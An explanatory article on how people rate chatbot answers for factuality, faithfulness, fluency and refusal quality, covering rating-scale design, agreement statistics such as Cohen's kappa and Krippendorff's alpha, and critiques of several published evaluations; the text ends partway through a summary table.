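# Human rating of chatbot answers for factuality, fluency and refusal quality

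## What raters judge, and how their agreement is measured

Human evaluation of a chatbot means having people read its responses and score them. These raters may be crowd workers, trained annotators or subject experts. For each response, they answer one or more questions, called rating items, such as "Is this answer true?" or "How fluent is it?" If the chatbot declined to answer, the items ask whether the refusal was warranted and well phrased. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a chatbot. Researchers also use them as the ground truth for testing automatic measures of text quality. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) warn that faults in the human ratings then carry over into the automatic measures.

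### One question and four responses

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a notice from a town library that lists opening times of 9 a.m. on weekdays and 10 a.m. on Saturday, with no entry for Sunday. If the user asks when the library opens on Saturday, the question is answerable because the notice gives the time. The same question about Sunday is unanswerable. Suppose also that the library is in fact closed on Sundays, which nobody could learn from the notice.

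The chatbot answers the Saturday question by saying that the library opens at 10 a.m. It might answer the Sunday question by saying that the library opens at noon, which leaves a whole afternoon for browsing. It might write only "I can't help with that." Or it might explain that the notice gives no Sunday hours, so it can't tell whether the library opens that day, and suggest asking the front desk.

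Factuality is whether what an answer states is true. The 10 a.m. answer is factual and the noon answer isn't. Faithfulness is whether the documents given to the chatbot support what it states. If the library did open at noon on Sundays, the noon answer would be factual but still unfaithful. If the notice were out of date, the 10 a.m. answer would be faithful but false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues, who divide hallucinations in summaries into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents the source, as when "former London mayoral candidate" becomes "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source doesn't contain, which may be true and even welcome.

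A response is fluent if it is grammatical, natural and easy to read, even if its claims are false. All four responses are fluent, and the one with the invented noon opening is arguably the most pleasant to read.

Both refusals are abstentions, meaning that the chatbot declined because it lacked the evidence to answer. In a safety refusal, the chatbot declines because its rules forbid the help. If the user had asked how to get into the library at night without setting off the alarm, the same words, "I can't help with that", would have been a safety refusal. In reply to the Saturday question, they would be a mistake, since the answer was on the page. A rater therefore has to see the question and the document before judging whether a refusal was called for.

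Refusal quality covers that judgement and whether the refusal is clear, polite, explained and useful. The explained refusal does better than the curt one on most of these. It also contains a claim that a rater can check, that the notice has no Sunday hours, so it can be scored for faithfulness. The curt refusal contains no claim about the library, so a rater has no basis for scoring its factuality.

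### From machine translation to chatbots

The rating items for how a text reads and what it conveys come from machine translation. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), an appendix to the report of a US advisory committee, describes an early and careful version of them. John B. Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and had 36 raters score sentences from them for intelligibility and for fidelity to the original. The intelligibility scale had nine points, each with an anchor, a written description of what the score means. The anchor for 9 began "Perfectly clear and intelligible. Reads like ordinary text". A 5 meant the reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study.

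Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first took what meaning they could from the translation. They then read the original, or a careful English version of it if they knew no Russian, and scored how much it added. A high score indicated an unfaithful translation. Among the raters without Russian, the most careful human translation averaged 8.30 for intelligibility, and the machine translations averaged between 4.73 and 5.72. Average scores for intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated, although Carroll had started from the view that the two qualities are independent in principle.

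The names "fluency" and "adequacy" appear in work for the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) had nine English speakers judge adequacy, how much of a reference translation's content appeared in the machine's version, and then fluency, how well formed each sentence was. They tried yes/no answers, a scale of 1 to 3 and a scale of 1 to 5. To compare these formats, they divided the variance between translation systems by the average variance within a system, so a higher ratio meant that a format distinguished the systems better. For adequacy, the five-point scale scored much higher than the three-point scale, 4.14 against 1.33. For fluency, the three-point scale scored slightly higher, 3.58 against 3.30. Yes/no answers scored lowest on both. Judging adequacy on the five-point scale took 11 minutes a passage and judging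 fluency took 4, whereas a panel of professional translators had needed 26.

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that a pair of five-point scales, one for adequacy and one for fluency, had become the most widely used method for human evaluation of machine translation. Adequacy ran from "None" through "Little", "Much" and "Most" to "All". Fluency ran from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". These labels are less detailed than Carroll's anchors. The judges had no instructions on how many errors separated one level of fluency from the next, and many made up their own rules.

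Researchers who build systems that write text from data adopted both items. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) lists fluency or readability, and accuracy or adequacy relative to the input, as the most common criteria in human ratings. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) used similar criteria for dialogue systems. Crowd workers scored utterances about restaurants and hotels for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. To judge naturalness, they answered the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?"

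Papers have reused the names of rating criteria more consistently than their meanings. Howcroft and colleagues, cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, reviewed 165 papers and found that "fluency" referred to 15 different criteria. More than half of the 478 rating questions did not define the criterion. Questions about refusals do not come from translation evaluation, because translation systems were never supposed to refuse.

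### Ordered scores and equal steps

Most of these items use a Likert scale, on which the rater picks one option from an ordered set, commonly 1 to 5. Some survey researchers use the term only for the sum of scores on several such items, but in the evaluation of generated text it usually means a single item.

The options on a rating scale are ordered, but they may not be equally spaced. On the 2007 adequacy scale, "Most" is better than "Much", and "Much" is better than "Little", but nobody established that the two steps are the same size. Scores are ordinal if they only have an order, and interval if the steps are also equal. An average has a firm meaning only for interval scores. *Evidence for Increased Discriminability*, a report on scales for judging machine translation, records the objection that means and standard deviations are therefore inappropriate for Likert data.

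Averaging ratings can rank chatbots wrongly when the gaps between the scale's options are unequal. Suppose raters give one chatbot 3 and 3 on two answers, and another 2 and 5. The second has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. But suppose the gap between 2 and 3 is wide and the gaps above it are narrow, so that the five options are worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. The first chatbot then averages 4 and the second 3.5, which reverses their ranking even though the raters chose the same options.

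Carroll tried to justify averaging the ratings. He built his scales by the method of equal-appearing intervals, a psychometric technique for choosing descriptions that people perceive as evenly spaced, and he had the raters time their reading with stopwatches. Mean reading time rose in a straight line as mean intelligibility fell, which he took as support for even spacing. This is some evidence, but it assumes that reading time is itself an even measure of difficulty. Researchers also average ratings from later scales, few of which come with any such check.

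Gatt and Krahmer point out that a five-point scale also has fixed ends, so a rater who has given the lowest score to one bad text cannot mark the next one as worse.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two raters may score the same refusal differently because at least one of them made a mistake, or because they have different standards for a good refusal. Agreement statistics measure how closely the scores match, not why they differ.

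Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond kappa* calculates Pₑ by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It suits two raters and unordered categories, such as polite or not polite.

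Take two raters who label 100 refusals:

| | Rater B: polite | Rater B: not polite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: polite | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: not polite | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.92. Each used "polite" 94 times and "not polite" 6 times, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), about 0.29. On the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers cite, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are only "fair".

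The raters agreed on 92 of 100 refusals, but kappa is only 0.29 because they rarely chose "not polite". Two people who labelled refusals "polite" at random 94% of the time would agree on about 89 of the 100 by chance. The raters therefore achieved only about 3 of the 11 or so agreements possible beyond chance. If they had instead agreed that 46 refusals were polite and 46 were not, and still disagreed on 8, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.84.

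Clinical researchers knew long before chatbots were rated that kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most cases fall into one category. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two tables, in each of which a pair of rheumatologists agreed on 38 of 46 cases. Kappa was 0.63 when they saw disease progression in 37 percent of cases, and lower when they saw it in 80 percent. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which two raters both chose "positive" in 90 cases, disagreed in 10, and never both chose "negative". Their raw agreement is 0.90, but kappa is −0.05, which is worse than chance.

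*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* lays out one complaint about kappa, which is that it treats raters' skill as luck. Raters may say "polite" nearly every time because nearly every refusal is polite, but kappa assumes that they are always guessing. Raw agreement, however, can rank a rater who doesn't read the refusals above an honest one. A rater who marks all 100 refusals polite without reading them agrees with rater B on 94, two more than the honest rater A did, but kappa for this pair is exactly 0.

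Statisticians have proposed several corrections, and they give widely different results on the politeness table. A version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence and bias gives 0.84. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91, as does Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend. That recommendation is hard to accept as it stands for refusals, because a politeness item is meant to find the rude ones, and a coefficient of 0.91 hides how poorly the raters agreed on them. Of the ten refusals that at least one rater called impolite, both raters called only two impolite. Cicchetti and Feinstein's older suggestion, to report agreement on each label separately, works better because it gives 0.96 for "polite" and 0.33 for "not polite".

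When a label is this rare, a single rating can also change kappa substantially. If rater B had changed one "polite" to "not polite" on a refusal that rater A had marked "not polite", kappa would have risen from 0.29 ("fair") to 0.42 ("moderate").

In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) had annotators tick boxes for three kinds of error in sentences that computers generated from diagrams of meaning. Average kappa was 0.44 for missing information, 0.37 for incomprehensible sentences and 0.35 for added information. The researchers blame unclear guidelines, and at least one annotator had counted certain tenses as added information. But kappa may also have been lower for some errors because they were rarer. Annotators ticked the three boxes on about 30, 22 and 18 percent of sentences respectively, the same order as the kappas. Three labels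 are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Scores on a scale, and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so it suits ordered scores poorly. When Callison-Burch and colleagues measured agreement on the five-point scales, a 4 against a 5 counted as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Pairs of judges gave identical scores 40 percent of the time for fluency and 38 percent for adequacy, which gave kappas of 0.250 and 0.226. These aren't quite Cohen's kappas, because the study set chance agreement at one in five instead of calculating it from the scores the judges used. Judges who favour a few scores agree by chance more often than that, so Cohen's method would probably have given lower values. The study also had judges score some sentences twice. They repeated their own fluency score only 63 percent of the time, so there is little reason to expect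 two different judges to agree more often.

Krippendorff's alpha handles ordered scores, any number of raters and missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores that different raters gave the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement expected from pooling all the scores and pairing them at random. The measure of disagreement depends on the type of data. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For interval scores, a mismatch counts as the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For ordinal scores, the size of a mismatch depends on how many of the ratings fall between the two ranks.

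Krippendorff works through a case with four raters, twelve items and 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 when the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 as ordinal and 0.849 as interval. It rises on the same ratings because most mismatches are between neighbouring scores, which the ordinal and interval versions count as smaller disagreements. An evaluator should therefore choose the version that suits the scale before seeing the results, and report which one was used. For a Likert item without evidence of equal steps, that is the ordinal version.

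Alpha also has the rare-label problem. The politeness table has 200 labels, 188 "polite" and 12 "not polite", with 8 splits. Alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (188 × 12), which is again 0.29. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes this problem for kappa-like measures in general and recommends checking each category's contribution separately.

For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Like an average, it assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. It has several forms, which can give different results. If one rater gives three refusals 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3 and 2, the ICC for consistency is 1 because it measures only whether the raters space the items alike,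 while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because it counts the difference in strictness as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing both forms along with the classical one-way version. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically harsher than others.

Whether an annotator's harshness distorts a comparison between systems depends on which systems each annotator rated. In the study by Manning and colleagues, annotators used a 0-to-100 slider very differently, but each rated every system equally often, so differences in harshness did not bias the comparison. They measured agreement on the sliders with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order and so ignores harshness. If each annotator had scored a different system, a harsh one could have given a good system low scores,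 and neither Spearman's correlation nor a consistency ICC would have revealed the problem.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any labels, as a first look | Chance inflates it |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels | Low and unstable when one label is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, gaps in the data, labels or scores | The value depends on the chosen measure of difference |
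| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores with roughly equal steps | Several forms, which give different values |

The ICC has a problem similar to the rare-label problem. If nearly every answer deserves a 5 for fluency, there is little variation between answers, so a few stray 4s can lower the coefficient. Chatbots now write well enough that this is normal for fluency ratings.

A second choice is whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of several. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, on judgements of recorded speech, uses the same ratings to report an ICC of 0.751 for a single judge and 0.99 for the average of all the judges. An evaluator can use the first figure to estimate how reliable one rater would be, and the second to decide how far to trust a mean score.

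The same agreement score can be called poor, fair or moderate, depending on the guideline used. Novikova and colleagues had three crowd workers score each utterance and obtained an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.45, which they called moderate agreement, following Landis and Koch. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* cites a guideline by Koo and Li that rates anything below 0.5 as poor. The speech corpus paper attributes different cut-offs to Koo and Li, under which 0.45 would be fair.

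## The case for scoring each quality on a labelled scale

Carroll's raters scored intelligibility and fidelity separately in 1966, and many people who evaluate chatbots still give each quality its own rating item and anchors, because answers fail in different ways that need different fixes. A chatbot that invents opening times has to learn to stick to its documents, while one that copies a whole page when the user wanted a single line has to learn to be brief. If raters gave each answer one overall grade, both chatbots might average 3, and their developers wouldn't know from that score what to fix.

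In *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2024), raters judged answers that two systems had written from Wikipedia passages, scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for faithfulness to the passages and separately for appropriateness as a reply. When a search program had chosen the passages, a small model that the researchers had trained for the task averaged 3.8 for faithfulness and 3.2 for appropriateness. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged 3.0 and 3.6. The means of the two scores, 3.5 for the small model and 3.3 for GPT-3.5, are close and hide the systems' opposite faults. The small model kept to its passages even when they had little to do with the question, while GPT-3.5 gave sensible replies that the passages didn't fully support.

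Separate scores also make comparison easier. If the anchors, questions and documents stay the same, a developer can rate a new chatbot next year and compare its scores with this year's without rating the old one again. Readers can also decide which quality matters most to them. A tax office may care most about faithfulness, while a language school may care most about fluency.

The documents have to stay the same because raters judge faithfulness against the evidence they are shown. Rosenthal and colleagues also had raters score reference answers written by people. These answers averaged 3.9 for faithfulness when raters saw the passages the writers had used, and 3.0 when raters saw the search program's passages instead. The drop is a poor measure of how well the answers were written.

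### Choosing items and writing anchors

Each item should cover one quality that can go wrong on its own, such as faithfulness to a passage. The appropriateness item in *CLAPNQ* combines several qualities. Raters had to judge, without using the passage, whether a response looked "appropriate, useful, concise, and complete". An answer can be complete but not concise, and raters couldn't record that with this item. *CLAPNQ* reports that raters often marked long answers as less appropriate.

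The researchers also ran a small test on 20 questions from their own dataset, with answers from a model trained on another dataset, ASQA. Those answers scored 3.9 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for appropriateness. They had to read examples to find that the answers contained extra information that the questions didn't require. A separate item for conciseness would probably have shown this fault in the scores.

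Raters need to know what each score means. *AnnoLLM* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists three parts of good instructions for crowd workers: a task description, a definition of each category and worked examples. On a rating scale, the categories are the scores, so every score needs a definition and preferably an example.

The fluency scale that Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, gave their raters has both. He and colleagues also used a five-point fluency scale, with definitions but no example sentences. In shortened form, the two scales run as follows:

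| Score | Elgaar and Amiri | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No grammatical errors, effortless to read | Extremely fluent, no grammatical errors |
| 4 | Slightly awkward, but no grammatical errors | Understandable, several grammatical errors |
| 3 | Noticeable problems, main meaning clear | Understandable to some extent, many grammatical errors |
| 2 | Many errors or incoherent structure, takes real effort | Not understandable, some parts fluent |
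| 1 | Nearly impossible to understand | Not understandable, no part fluent |

The anchors that He and colleagues wrote mix two qualities. The low scores depend mainly on whether the reader can understand the text, and the high ones on how many grammatical errors it has. A text with exactly one error fits neither 4 nor 5. An incomprehensible text with no grammatical errors could get either a 2 or a 5. Stilted but correct prose would probably get a 5, since no anchor mentions naturalness.

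Elgaar and Amiri also combine two qualities, grammar and logical flow, in one scale, but they tell raters what to do when the two conflict. If one is perfect and the other flawed, the score can't go above 3. A rater who hesitates between two scores should choose the lower one if the text needed rereading. Raters also had to ignore factual correctness, content quality and completeness, so a well-written but false text can still score 5. Each score has an example sentence for comparison, and the one for 3 includes "she decide to walk in the park because nice weather".

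The two studies got very different spreads of scores. Three raters used the scale of He and colleagues on 100 conversations written by ChatGPT, and 297 of their 300 scores were 5 and the other three were 4. ChatGPT writes grammatically, so better anchors might not have changed much, but a scale can't be used to rank anything if nearly everything gets the top score. Elgaar and Amiri had two raters score texts that four older or smaller systems wrote for 40 prompts, and the systems' average scores ranged from 3.73 to 4.60.

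Agreement was nevertheless low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. This may be partly because plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete mismatch. The example sentence for a 4 may also have confused the raters. It has someone walking in the park "for enjoying the weather", which many readers would call a grammatical error, but the definition of a 4 rules out errors.

He and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.55, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. But that figure covers relevance and consistency as well as fluency, so it gives almost no information about agreement on fluency. Kappa for fluency alone would be −0.01 if the three fluency scores of 4 went to three different conversations, and 1 if they all went to the same one.

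### From pilot round to final score

Faulty anchors are easiest to fix in a pilot round. All raters score the same few dozen answers, compare their scores and discuss any answer whose scores differ by two or more points. The evaluator then rewrites the anchors that caused the disagreements and leaves the pilot answers out of the results, because the raters reached agreement on them through discussion. Rosenthal and colleagues ran training and pilots on about 100 questions before their annotators began to write reference answers. The same annotators later rated the answers, so they knew the material well. The paper doesn't mention a separate pilot for the rating items.

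The best number of scale points depends on the item. White et al. found that five points distinguished translation systems much better than three for adequacy, but not for fluency. He et al. used five points for fluency and three for relevance and consistency. In *CLAPNQ*, Rosenthal et al. used four, so raters had no middle option and had to lean one way. More points help only if raters can tell neighbouring scores apart, and an evaluator who can't write a distinct description for each score probably has too many points. The *CLAPNQ* scale runs from "No" to "Yes" with no description of 2 or 3, so raters had to guess what separates them, and later raters may guess differently.

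Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, because a system's reputation could affect the score. They should also see the answers in random order, since a mediocre answer looks worse straight after a good one. Rosenthal and colleagues took both precautions. Even with the names hidden, annotators who helped write the reference answers may recognise the style or prefer answers that follow the rules they were taught. Raters can also recognise a system that always refuses in the same words once they have seen the message a few times.

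Most of these studies used three raters for each answer. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, estimates how much extra raters help. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability (r) of 0.5, averaging the scores of three raters raises it to 0.75, and averaging five raises it to 0.83. Since the gain is much smaller after three raters, an evaluator with money left may do better to have more answers rated.

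The evaluator then has to turn three scores into one. If the raters give 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. The median suits ordinal scores, and one careless rater can't move it far. For faithfulness, however, the median can hide a real error, because the rater who gave the 1 may be the only one who checked a date against the passage. A sensible compromise is to use the median but recheck any answer whose scores differ by two or more points.

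### Four qualities in 159 tasks

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of document-based chatbots, followed most of this protocol. Its benchmark has 110 conversations in which annotators questioned a chatbot about documents and corrected its responses as they went. The documents came from Wikipedia, a financial advice forum, government websites and a cloud provider's technical manuals. Each user question, together with the conversation before it, counts as one task, for a total of 842.

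For the human evaluation, the researchers took five conversations from each of the four collections, which gave 159 tasks. Raters saw the conversation so far, the relevant passages and three responses in random order without names. One response came from GPT-4o, one from Llama 3.1 405B, and one was the reference that annotators had corrected. Three raters scored each response from 1 ("Low") to 4 ("High") on four items:

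- faithfulness, whether the passages or earlier turns support the response
- appropriateness, whether it is relevant to the question
- naturalness, whether it sounds natural
- completeness, whether it includes everything in the passages that bears on the question

That comes to 5,724 scores. The researchers took the median of the three raters' scores for each response, and the table shows the averages of these medians.

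| | Faithfulness | Appropriateness | Naturalness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Rater agreement | 89.6% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 90.3% |

Both models did about as well as the references on appropriateness and naturalness, but trailed them by 0.3 on faithfulness and 0.2 on completeness. The models already write well and stay on topic, so a developer can focus on keeping them to the passages and making sure they don't leave things out. The researchers also combined the four scores into a harmonic mean, which is 3.8 for the references and 3.6 for both models, but this doesn't show which qualities need work. When raters compared responses in pairs, they also preferred the references and found little difference between the two models.

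The smaller differences are less reliable. The scores cover 152 tasks, so a gap of 0.3 is equivalent to about 46 answers having a median rating one point lower. A gap of 0.1 is equivalent to about 15, and rounding can make a much smaller gap look like 0.1. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The tasks also come from only 20 conversations, so one difficult conversation can lower several scores at once. The raters came from the same pool of annotators as the people who corrected the references, so they may have favoured answers made to their own standards.

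The table omits the other seven tasks because the scores cover only questions that the passages answer at least in part. For the few unanswerable questions, Katsis and colleagues report that raters liked Llama's responses least and that Llama still made up answers, but they give no scores on the four items. Those items would have suited refusals badly anyway, since a good refusal can't include all the relevant information from the passages if they contain none.

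### What 95.6 percent agreement shows

Raters apparently agreed most about naturalness, but naturalness scores were also close to the maximum for every system. According to an appendix to *MTRAG*, three raters agreed if they all gave the same score, or if two gave the same score and the third was one point away. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 count as agreement, but 4, 4 and 2 don't. The researchers didn't correct for chance, so raters who chose randomly between 3 and 4 would agree 100 percent of the time.

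A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that three raters don't read the responses at all. Each gives a 4 at random 90 percent of the time, a 3 in 8 percent of cases and a 2 in 2 percent. They disagree, by this definition, only when their three scores include both a 4 and a 2. The chance that they agree is therefore the chance of no 2, plus the chance of no 4, minus the chance of neither:

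0.98³ + 0.10³ − 0.08³ = 0.942

These raters would agree on 94.2 percent of responses, against the 95.6 percent that Katsis and colleagues report. Their medians would average 3.97, which also rounds to 4.0. The real raters surely read the responses, but the agreement figure can't show that they could tell a more natural response from a less natural one. It does support the more modest claim that raters very rarely found a response unnatural enough to score it two points below the others.

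The lower figure for faithfulness, 89.6 percent, may be better evidence of real agreement. If raters scored at random, giving 55 percent 4s, 27 percent 3s, 12 percent 2s and 6 percent 1s, their medians would average about 3.5, as the models' did, but they would agree only about 60 percent of the time. However, if they split their scores evenly between 3 and 4, the average would also be 3.5 and chance agreement would be 100 percent. The published averages don't show which distribution is closer to the real one. A count of how many 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s the raters gave would show this, and He and colleagues did publish such a count for their scales.

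Rosenthal and colleagues report agreement of 88 percent on faithfulness and 73 percent on appropriateness when raters saw the original passages, and 91 and 68 percent when they saw passages the search program retrieved. They don't explain how they calculated these figures, so the figures can't safely be compared with those in *MTRAG*. Agreement on appropriateness may have been lower in both cases because the item covered four qualities at once and raters weighed them differently. Faithfulness may also be easier to agree on, because raters can check it against a text. These scores, too, cover only answerable questions. The sample had 40 answerable questions in each set-up and 10 labelled unanswerable, although raters found relevant passages for half of those 10.

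### Two questions in one refusal item

Two preprints do include rating items for refusals. *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents SALU, a way of training a model to recognise questions that its documents can't answer. *Contextual Candor* (Robinson and Rivera, 2025) presents RUL, a method with the same aim. In both studies, raters scored responses from 1 to 5, with verbal labels only at the ends of the scale.

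Lin and colleagues compared four systems. The first was a general model with no extra training, and the second was a model trained only to answer questions. The third added a separate classifier to the question-answering model, which replaced the model's response with a fixed refusal message whenever it judged a question unanswerable. The fourth, SALU, had also learned to refuse with a fixed message. Raters scored factuality on answerable questions, fluency on all questions, and two further qualities on unanswerable ones.

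| System | Factuality | Fluency | Appropriateness of abstention | Avoidance of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Trained to answer | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Trained to answer, plus classifier | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| SALU | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Scoring each quality separately is useful here. The model trained only to answer is fluent and mostly factual when an answer exists but very bad at admitting when there isn't one, and an overall grade would show this less plainly.

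The abstention item is harder to interpret because it covers both whether the system "correctly identified the unanswerability" and whether its refusal was "suitable, polite, and clear". Survey researchers call such an item double-barrelled because it combines two questions but allows only one answer. A rater who sees a correct but rude refusal has to choose whether to score its correctness or its tone.

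The classifier system and SALU make the problem concrete, because each always refuses in the same words. The paper doesn't say whether their two messages are the same. If they are, wording can't explain why one system scored 4.0 and the other 4.8. Another possible explanation is how often each system refused when it should have. The paper gives the recall of each system, normally the share of unanswerable questions that it recognised, as 0.908 for the classifier system and 0.934 for SALU. If raters gave every correct refusal a 5 and every fabricated answer a 1, the average score would be

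5 × recall + 1 × (1 − recall)

This predicts 4.63 for the classifier system and 4.74 for SALU. SALU's actual score of 4.8 is close, but the classifier system's 4.0 is far below the prediction. Raters may have disliked its message and given correct refusals about 4.3 on average, or they may have loved the message but the classifier caught only 75 percent of the unanswerable questions in their sample. Either would produce a 4.0, so the developer can't tell from the score whether to improve the message or the classifier.

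The recall figures may also be unreliable. The model trained only to answer has a recall of 0.710, which predicts a score of 3.84, but raters gave it 1.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues report that this model made up answers to nearly 90 percent of unanswerable questions. That predicts a score of about 1.4, which is close to the raters' score but inconsistent with the recall. One hint that raters mostly scored the decision to refuse is that every system's abstention score is within 0.3 of its score for avoiding hallucination, which doesn't measure politeness.

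Robinson and Rivera had raters who didn't know the systems' names compare RUL with a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a standard question-answering dataset that includes unanswerable questions. RUL scored 4.3 for factual correctness, 4.5 for fluency and coherence, and 4.6 for the helpfulness and appropriateness of its refusals. The other model scored 3.8, 4.2 and 2.5. The refusal item again covers several qualities: whether the refusal is clear, polite and offers useful information, such as a reason or a way to rephrase the question.

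RUL refused 92 percent of unanswerable questions, and the other model refused 68.5 percent. The paper doesn't explain how raters scored the refusal item when a system made up an answer instead. If they gave made-up answers a 1, the actual refusals averaged about 4.9 for RUL and 3.2 for the other model. If they skipped those answers, the refusals averaged the published 4.6 and 2.5. RUL's refusals scored much higher either way, so the wording apparently did improve.

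A separate count shows one way RUL improved. Raters gave a refusal one point for a reason and one for a suggestion, and RUL averaged 1.8 out of 2 against 0.9. This count is more useful to a developer than the 4.6. Raters did not score politeness separately, so we can't tell whether RUL is more polite. Robinson and Rivera had trained RUL with rewards for refusals that are clear, give a short explanation and suggest next steps. The ratings show that the training achieved its aim, but they don't show that users want such refusals.

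Neither paper reports how many raters took part, how many responses they scored or how well they agreed. Without these figures, the gap between 4.0 and 4.8 is hard to interpret. If raters scored only ten refusals for each system, two fabricated answers scored 1 instead of 5 would account for the whole gap, whereas with 500 refusals it would take 100 such answers.

### A sheet that separates the decision from the wording

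None of this is a reason to avoid scoring on a labelled scale. The refusal items failed because they combined more than one quality, and an evaluator can fix them by giving each quality its own item. The following sheet is untested and would need its own pilot round.

| Item | When to answer it | Options and anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Do the documents answer the question? | Before reading the response | Fully / partly / not at all |
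| Does the response decline? | Always | No / in part / completely |
| Faithfulness | If the response makes any claim | 1: the main claim has no support. 2: the main claim has support, but an important detail doesn't. 3: only a minor detail lacks support. 4: everything has support |
| Completeness | If it gives an answer | 1: misses the main point. 2: has the main point but misses something important. 3: misses a minor point. 4: misses nothing relevant |
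| Clarity of the refusal | If it declines | 1: the reader can't tell that it declined. 2: the reader can tell only after rereading. 3: plainly declines, but not clear which part. 4: clear at once what it declined |
| Politeness of the refusal | If it declines | 1: insults or blames the user. 2: curt or dismissive. 3: neutral. 4: courteous |
| Reason | If it declines | None / wrong / correct |
| Next step | If it declines | None / unusable / usable |
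| Fluency | Always | 1 to 5, with an example sentence for each score |

Raters don't need to rate separately whether the refusal was warranted, because the first two items already determine that. They judge the documents before reading the response so that they don't assume from a confident response that the documents contain an answer.

On the library question about Sunday, the answer that invented a noon opening would get a 1 for faithfulness and a high score for fluency, and raters would leave the refusal items blank. "I can't help with that" would count as a correct decision and a clear refusal, but it would get a 2 for politeness and "none" for both the reason and the next step. The refusal that explains the gap in the notice and suggests asking the front desk would score well on every item. With the item that Lin and colleagues used, raters would have had to score how politely the noon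 answer refused, even though it didn't refuse.

This sheet would split the classifier system's 4.0 into a share of correct refusals and a score for the message. It can also save work when a system always refuses in the same words. A dozen raters could judge the politeness of that message once, instead of three raters judging it on every response. Raters would still have to check the stated reason each time, because a message such as "The documents don't cover this" is wrong when the documents do cover the question.

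### What to report with the scores

The six studies differ widely in how much they tell a reader who wants to judge or repeat their ratings.

| Study | Scale | Raters per response | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katsis and colleagues | 1–4, ends labelled | 3 | 159 tasks, 3 responses each | 89.6–95.6% on the four items, method explained |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 1–4, ends labelled | 3 | 50 questions in each set-up, 3 responses each | 68–91% on the two items, method not explained |
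| Elgaar and Amiri | 1–5, every score defined, with examples | 2 | 40 prompts, 4 systems | Cohen's kappa 0.32 |
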